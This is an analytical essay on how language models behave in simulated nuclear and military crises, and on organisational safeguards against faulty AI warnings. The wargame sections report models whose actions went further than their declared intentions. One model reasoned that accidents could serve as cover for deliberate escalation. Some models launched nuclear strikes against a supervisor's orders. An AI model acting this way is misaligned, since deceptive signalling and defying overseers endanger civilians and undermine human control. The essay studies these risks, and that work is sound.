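The aggressiveness score was the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they answered directly. They became more aggressive, and closer to the human teams, when they first wrote out a discussion between team members. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as its discussions grew longer.

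The human teams often escalated too. Of those that chose de-escalatory actions in the first round, about 65% chose aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, which is not clearly different from the human result, and about 85% for the other two models. A government that replaced its experts with GPT-4 might not have received more warlike advice in this crisis, but it would have received different advice on about half of the possible actions.

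The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these orders to the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, presumably because the first two priorities outweighed the third. An officer who tells a chatbot to put the troops' safety first might likewise get a more forceful plan than intended.

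The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with each other. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A staff that asked one of these models to stage a debate would have heard little real disagreement.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players declared an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

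Payne measured escalation by the highest level each side reached. In 95% of the games, at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use, the use of nuclear weapons in the area of the fighting. This figure may overstate how often players used the weapons, because it appears to include anyone who went straight to a higher level, and one of the higher levels involves only a threat. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that randomly made some actions more violent than the player intended.

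None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when they were losing. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation lies in the rules of the game. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally took territory from the other in proportion to the gap, and a side with a large enough lead won. A player who conceded would usually lose ground, and the models had the results of earlier turns, which showed this. In 1962, by contrast, both leaders could claim to have gained something, since the Soviet missiles left Cuba and the United States promised not to invade.

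GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost all four games against other models. With one, it typically peaked above the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes and won six games out of eight. Much of this difference may again reflect the rules, because a player who is behind on the last turn has little to lose by escalating. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a staff officer who tells a model "we must decide by six o'clock" would want to know whether those words alone make its advice more forceful.

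The games also show how signals can fail. The models' actions matched their declarations about 70% of the time. Claude's usually matched when the stakes were low, but in 70% of cases its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Random accidents made signals harder to read, because only the player that had one was told it was an accident. Claude even reasoned that an accident could serve as cover for deliberate escalation, a kind of bluff that makes a rival's intentions hard to judge.

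### Asking a model what to do

Officials are more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a country. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They described a crisis, named the state that had to act and asked the model to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They used 76 of these scenarios and another 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

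In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Random choice would have selected one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time.

These figures cannot show whether the advice leans too far towards force, because Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions. A nuclear threat might be reasonable for a state that faces invasion, and some states threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But advice that readily includes nuclear threats could make them seem more normal to the officials who read it.

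The advice also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not notice this, and one who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Two rivals consulting the same model could therefore get quite different advice about the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

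The list of options left out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting an ally, sending a private message or seeking more information. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a problem down so that tempers can cool. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions covering all the topics, the models proposed their own alternative 40 times. Most of these were close to what the model usually chose. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force, so the fixed list may have made the models look slightly more forceful than they were.

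### Whether newer models are more restrained

| Study | Models | Runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-4-Base | 10 per model and situation | Points for each action | All escalated at first; nuclear attacks rare except by GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per set-up | Aggressive minus de-escalatory actions | Milder or harsher than experts, depending on model and set-up |
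| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | Highest level reached | Tactical nuclear level or above in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 per prompt | Share of answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% |

The table shows no clear trend over time. GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks in the study by Rivera and colleagues, while the newer GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level or beyond in 64% of its games in Payne's study. But the tests were so different that the models' age may explain little of this gap. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Telling it that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points.

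*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes tests from 2025 on 12 models newer than those of Rivera and colleagues, including o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results were similar to the earlier ones, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk in these tests. Models even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

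Later papers sometimes make the evidence sound more one-sided than it is. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues found models "significantly more aggressive" than human participants, but Lamparth and colleagues claim only that models can be more aggressive, and two of the three models they tested were milder in some set-ups. This suggests that a lean towards force can appear under certain rules and prompts. An armed force would have to test for it in the system it uses, with the instructions and documents its staff would provide.

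*The Prompt War (2025)* adds that long contests between models escalate in patterns too complex for anyone to isolate simple causes. It proposes asking a model about many possible military interventions and randomly varying their features, such as how widely other countries condemn them. This would make it easier to find out what changes a model's advice, but not whether anyone would follow that advice.

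### An experiment with officials and slanted advice

None of these simulations included a person who could reject what the model proposed. Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to advise officials than to act alone, and that advice was safer, but feared that officials might carry out the proposals with little thought. In an experiment on deference, Kahn and colleagues tested whether cadets followed wrong advice about an aircraft, but not whether they accepted advice to attack more readily than advice to wait.

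An experiment could close both gaps by giving officials advice with a known slant. Each official would read several short crisis scenarios, some with no advice and others with advice favouring restraint or force. Researchers would write the advice with a language model whose slant they had already measured over many runs. They would present half of the advice as coming from AI and half as coming from a human analyst, and would let officials wait or ask for more information. The decisions officials made without advice would provide the human baseline that Jensen and colleagues lacked.

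The results could reveal a problem even with a balanced adviser. Suppose 30% of officials choose force without advice, 40% do so after forceful advice and 25% after restrained advice. If the software gives each kind of advice half the time, the share who choose force is

(40% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 32.5%

Even software that is not biased towards force or restraint could make force more likely if officials are more easily persuaded to attack than to wait. If they are more easily persuaded to wait, they would partly correct for a model biased towards force.

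Such a study would need many officials. A common rule of thumb gives the number in each group that researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%:

16 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 364

Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts in all, so each official would have to judge several crises. Another article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames run like scientific experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions for statistical tests. Teams of officials could then play against each other under a deadline, with differently slanted advice on each side. That would show whether a team notices when its rival is trying to back down, which a survey of individuals cannot test.

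## Whether states with weak safeguards run the greater risk

Some scholars think that whether bad advice from warning software does harm depends more on the organisation than on the algorithm or the person at the screen, because two armed forces could respond quite differently to the same false alarm from the same software. One may have tested the software in winter and know that snow makes it unreliable. The other may have installed it only last month and have a duty officer who cannot reach headquarters.

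If they are right, governments with weak safeguards would seem the most likely to start a war on a machine's advice. But the evidence is considerably better for organisations than for states, and even a rich military can weaken its own checks.

### Cheap predictions and difficult judgments

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how much worse it would be to bomb a fuel truck than to miss a launcher.

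A simple rule from decision theory shows why an officer needs both. Attacking makes sense only if the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is higher than

cost of a wrong attack ÷ (cost of a wrong attack + cost of wrongly waiting)

If a wrong attack would do nine times as much harm as wrongly waiting, the officer needs to be 90% sure that the vehicle is a launcher before attacking. If both would do equal harm, 50% is enough. A reliable prediction of 70% therefore justifies an attack in the second case but not the first.

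Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, judgment becomes more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They expect AI's usefulness to depend on how much data is available and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting |
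| Difficult judgments | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Deciding whether a rival is about to attack requires a difficult judgment based on scarce data. Organisations make mistakes when they treat that question like a logistics problem. A minister who asks whether the rival will attack by Friday may receive a percentage that looks as reliable as a forecast of how many tyres the army will need.

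On this argument, even junior staff will have to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and what an attack would mean politically. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether China's army has the skill, flexibility and experience to make its AI work in wartime, but do not answer. They also think that an enemy that cannot beat a well-run force will try to undermine its judgment with disinformation and poisoned data, or divide it from its allies.

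Their essay draws on economics and military history and offers no measurements. It also appeared before chatbots, which can recommend an attack as easily as they estimate its chance of success. A staff that accepts such a recommendation has handed the chatbot the judgment that the two authors expected people to keep.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay explains why AI that works well in business may disappoint in war. Companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems and courts to enforce the rules, while wars are rare, confusing and largely lawless.

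Lindsay revives a 1980s objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas pointed out that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Military software usually became reliable because people repaired it in use. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and crews in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. A good organisation facing a sudden crisis would have the same problem.

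### What the Army and Navy taught their crews

Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Army ran its Patriot air defence system with how the US Navy ran Aegis. The two systems do nearly the same job, which makes it easier to see the effect of the organisation running them. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and in their most automatic settings both fire unless a person stops them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves a crew little time. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, so crews had little reason to doubt it.

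On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

In some of these incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, so a crew member had to confirm the target, and did. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system operated by badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic. Changing the mode would not have helped much without better training.

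The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several other faults. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad, so the software classified the descending aircraft as one. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. Over-trust helps explain why nobody stopped the launch, but not why the software misclassified the aircraft or why the crew had so little information to check the classification against.

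The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, and they could do it by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty, but the same passage told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A sailor who followed this advice could distrust the equipment and still fire at an airliner. A crew's response to uncertainty may matter as much as how far it trusts the equipment.

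This is one comparison between two services with different tasks. Patriot crews were guarding against ballistic missiles, which arrive faster than most threats to a ship, so the Army's preference for automation was partly reasonable. The case shows that a service can teach its crews to over-trust automation, but not how many of the accidents resulted from that teaching.

### Faults that begin with the contract

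Kahn and colleagues start with weapons already in service, as do two well-known theories of accidents. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems that are tightly coupled, so that one fault quickly causes another. Such systems need central control to handle fast-moving faults, but they also need people on the spot to make decisions about puzzling ones, and no organisation can fully provide both.

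High reliability theory is more hopeful than normal accidents theory. Its supporters point to the US Navy's aircraft carriers and submarines, where crews defer to whoever knows most, study their failures and move authority up or down as the situation requires. If high reliability theory is right, strong institutions should greatly reduce a state's risk, but normal accidents theory implies that extra layers of checking may only add complexity.

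Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because officials and contractors make many dangerous choices years earlier, when they design the software. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

One of his examples is another Patriot failure. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a binary number that was slightly too small. Each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

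0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

Ding writes that specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer so long without restarting it. The crew could not see the error on their screens. An instruction to restart every few hours would have been enough, so this was a failure of communication between the software's developers and its users.

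He blames the waterfall model, in which a team settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests in sequence. Soldiers try the product only near the end, when a confusing screen or a hidden fault is expensive to fix. An Army psychologist recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The Army had already spent the money, so soldiers had to use the interface.

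Ding traces the 2003 shootdowns to the same weak ties between developers and crews. He contrasts this with the US Air Force's Kessel Run unit, which developed software in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. He credits that software with reducing safety risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Large contractors have little reason to work this way, since they might lose business to more flexible competitors.

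All four of his case studies come from the United States, and he cannot say how many waterfall projects never caused an accident. Still, his argument makes it harder to rank states by risk. A country that imports its warning software probably has even less influence on the design than an American sergeant does. It could train its officers well and still receive software with a fault like the one at Dhahran.

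### How to recognise a weak safeguard

"Weak institutions" is too vague to test. If people call a state's safeguards weak because it had an accident, the claim that weak safeguards cause accidents becomes true by definition. A fair test needs signs that an outsider could, at least in principle, check beforehand:

- Independent testing: someone other than the supplier tests the software and has the power to delay it.
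- Trained operators: crews have to pass an exam that covers how the system fails.
- Freedom to report bad news: an officer can report a fault or a mistake without losing a career.
- Reliable communications: a unit can reach its commander and has clear orders for when it cannot.
- Legal review: a lawyer can object before an attack.
- A working line to the rival: officials on both sides answer it, and use it for embarrassing news.

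A state may be strong on some of these and weak on others, so a single label for the whole country can mislead.

The earlier works on AI and crises offer limited support for the claim that states with weak safeguards run the greater risk. Horowitz, Scharre and their colleagues (2018), Zachary Davis, and Melanie Sisson did not set out to compare countries by the strength of their safeguards, so none of them makes the claim in this form. Sisson's workshop summary comes closest, with its warning about undertested tools, but competition can push any state into using those.

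### An airliner over Tehran and a missile in Pakistan

Two accidents show what can happen when safeguards fail. Nobody has established that AI played a part in either, so they are evidence only about organisations.

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and waited for an American response. A few hours later, an air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off from the city's main airport. All 176 people on board died.

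Iranian investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after the unit moved. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital. The operator tried to report the target, but the message never reached the coordination centre. He fired without the approval his orders required. Iran had also kept its airspace open to civilian flights.

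A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it criticised Iran's account as incomplete and put much of the blame on senior officials. Because Iran was investigating itself, its report may well overstate the operator's responsibility, but it also describes failures of training and communications. Iranian officials publicly denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and according to press accounts, Revolutionary Guard commanders did not tell Iran's president the truth until two days after the crash. If so, he could not have explained his own forces' actions to anyone during those two days, in a crisis with the United States.

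In the second accident, on 9 March 2022, India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. It flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and landed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Five months later, its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. One of them challenged the decision in court, saying he had been trained only for maintenance.

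India and Pakistan have a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it to warn of the launch. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had announced it. The two countries' agreement to notify each other of missile tests covered ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles. Pakistan did not retaliate, partly because the missile carried no warhead and relations were fairly calm. The same launch during a border crisis could have looked like the start of an attack.

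AI could have made either accident worse, for instance by labelling the airliner a cruise missile. It might also have helped, since a program that compared radar tracks with departures from Tehran's airport could have identified Flight PS752 at once. But the identification would still have had to reach an operator whose messages were not getting through.

These cases give only limited support to the claim about states, because countries with better safeguards have had similar accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had poor communications, a misidentified aircraft and little time, and the crew of the Vincennes served in one of the world's best-trained navies. The clearest difference came afterwards, when Britain published its findings on the Tornado and the US Army retrained its Patriot crews. Strong institutions may therefore be more effective at preventing repeat accidents than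 initial ones.

### Autocracies and South Asia

Autocracies seem likely to have trouble with the third safeguard, since officers who fear their leader may hide mistakes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests another reason for concern. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might disobey an order or join a coup. Software could let a small group of loyalists control more weapons and put fewer people between the leader and a nuclear launch. Such a leader might therefore accept more risk from automation.

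But Horowitz notes that autocrats may at first be sceptical of machines because they also dislike giving up control. He thinks distrust of their own people could eventually outweigh this. His argument is about incentives, and he says evidence on AI in nuclear forces is too thin to support a strong conclusion. Regime type is also a poor substitute for examining a state's safeguards. India is a democracy, yet its BrahMos accident involved failures with procedures and a hotline.

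Bad advice is a particular worry in South Asia because missiles could cross the border in minutes. The military hotline there has a mixed record. India failed to use it in 2022, but senior officers used it in May 2025 to arrange an end to four days of fighting. A hotline can work very well once both sides want to stop, but it is of little use if a government is too embarrassed to call. Neither episode shows how officers would treat an AI warning.

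Counting accidents would not show whether states with weak safeguards run the greater risk, because secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. Inspectors and journalists are more likely to expose a false alarm in an open state than in a closed one, so a list of known errors could make the countries with the best safeguards look the most dangerous.

### The states that adopt most

The danger also depends on how much AI a state uses. Lindsay expects military AI to spread mainly in well-organised settings, because it needs orderly data and settled procedures. A ministry that keeps its records on paper, for example, has little data that the software can use. If he is right, the states with the weakest safeguards may be the ones that rely on AI least.

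An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose that 5% of AI reports are wrong in both of two countries. The first has weak checks that miss 60% of the errors, but it uses only 100 reports a year. The second misses only 10%, but it uses 2,000:

100 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 missed errors a year

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 10 missed errors a year

Each report is six times as dangerous in the first country, but the second country acts on more than three times as many mistakes. If the second country weakened its checks so much that they missed 40% of mistakes, it would act on 40 mistakes a year.

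Lindsay wrote mainly about systems that an armed force has to build around its own data. A commercial chatbot needs much less preparation, and an official in a poorly organised ministry can open one in a browser. Weak states may therefore adopt AI that writes fluent political assessments before they adopt AI that guides missiles, which would put the risk closer to the leader's own decisions.

The United States is the clearest example of fast adoption. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend. One of his seven flagship projects would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying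 out a strike.

Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to AI. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. Some delays probably are operational risks, since a useful warning tool does nothing while it waits for approval. But independent testers are a weaker safeguard now that a board can overrule them for causing delay.

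He also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out where each model fails and tell officers. In the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, pilots had to cope with new flight software that Kahn and colleagues say Boeing had not explained well.

Some of the strategy is close to what Ding recommends. Hegseth wants users to try AI tools in the field, developers to collect their comments within days, and small teams to compete. This could expose a confusing screen much sooner than a traditional contract would. But the memo measures success by speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. A tool that officers use constantly and trust too much could score well on speed and usage, and perhaps on mission effect until it failed.

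### A safeguard that shrank without a decision

A review of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm shows how quickly a rich military can lose checks it spent years building. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) examined a 2022 action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

That month, a senior policy official and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work stalled. One regional or functional command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another said they did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives.

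The plan addressed civilian casualties rather than AI, but several of its measures would also catch bad machine advice. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, whose job includes questioning whether a target is what it seems, and then stopped paying for the instructors. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence officers use for degrees of certainty. In the border example, such words could determine whether the "70% likely" reaches a minister. The DoD Inspector General judged that the work on standardisation did not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed that judgment.

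The proposed cuts caused only some of the trouble. Hiring was slow from the beginning, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

The DoD Inspector General wrote in its review that the department "may not comply" with a policy that the law requires it to have. Critics have described the findings more strongly. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that the service was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* also treats the violation as a finding.

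In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut staff at its centre for protecting civilians and scrapped a database of harm, and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant might help the remaining staff assess more cases. But like any second check, it would need data and models independent of the targeting software.

These changes show that a country's safeguards can change a great deal in a year, so a ranking based on wealth or form of government would soon be out of date. They don't show that the United States now has weaker safeguards than Iran or Pakistan. An American watchdog published its criticism, members of Congress questioned an Army leader in public, and reporters followed up. No one has linked the changes to the false report about the Chinese ship.

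### Fear of losing the arsenal

Horowitz offers a rival explanation for which nuclear states will take dangerous risks with AI. He thinks it depends mainly on how confident a state is in its second strike, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure some of its missiles would survive can wait when a warning arrives. He and his colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that a state without that confidence might automate more.

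This would explain why American officials have been cautious about AI in nuclear command. A US Air Force general said in 2016 that he wanted a human crew aboard the B-21 bomber, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that highly vulnerable nuclear powers "such as North Korea or even Pakistan" might be more tempted by automation, but he presents this as a question to be settled with evidence.

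In Horowitz's account, trust also changes over time. When a technology is new, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most likely. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come closer to its real performance. A vulnerable state that automates during the early period would have a strong motive to automate and a poor sense of what the system can do. The order can vary, since Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early excitement and that an accident can set adoption back.

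Russia does not fit the theory well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so it should feel fairly secure. Yet it has promoted Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz argues that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so relies more on nuclear weapons. That may be correct, but it adds a second cause to the theory, and with enough such additions the theory could explain almost any state's choices.

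The theory is also about nuclear forces, so it does not explain why the United States, which has a very secure arsenal, has adopted AI so quickly for intelligence and targeting, where a mistake could start a crisis.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about nuclear warning in some states. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol and relies on it staying hidden. Suppose new sensors made the submarine much easier to track. If safeguards matter most, British officers would still test their software and question its warnings. If Horowitz is right, the government would come under pressure to automate no matter how good its institutions were. He doubts such tracking is close, because the ocean is large and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications.

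Both explanations could hold at different stages. Fear for the arsenal would influence whether a state hands a dangerous task to AI, and safeguards would influence what happens when the AI is wrong. A vulnerable state with poor communications and no independent testers would then have the worst combination. It would also be hard to help if Horowitz is right that states that doubt their second-strike capability will be the least willing to promise that a human will always control a nuclear launch. An outside government might reduce the danger more by making that state feel less exposed to a surprise attack than by offering it training on automation bias.
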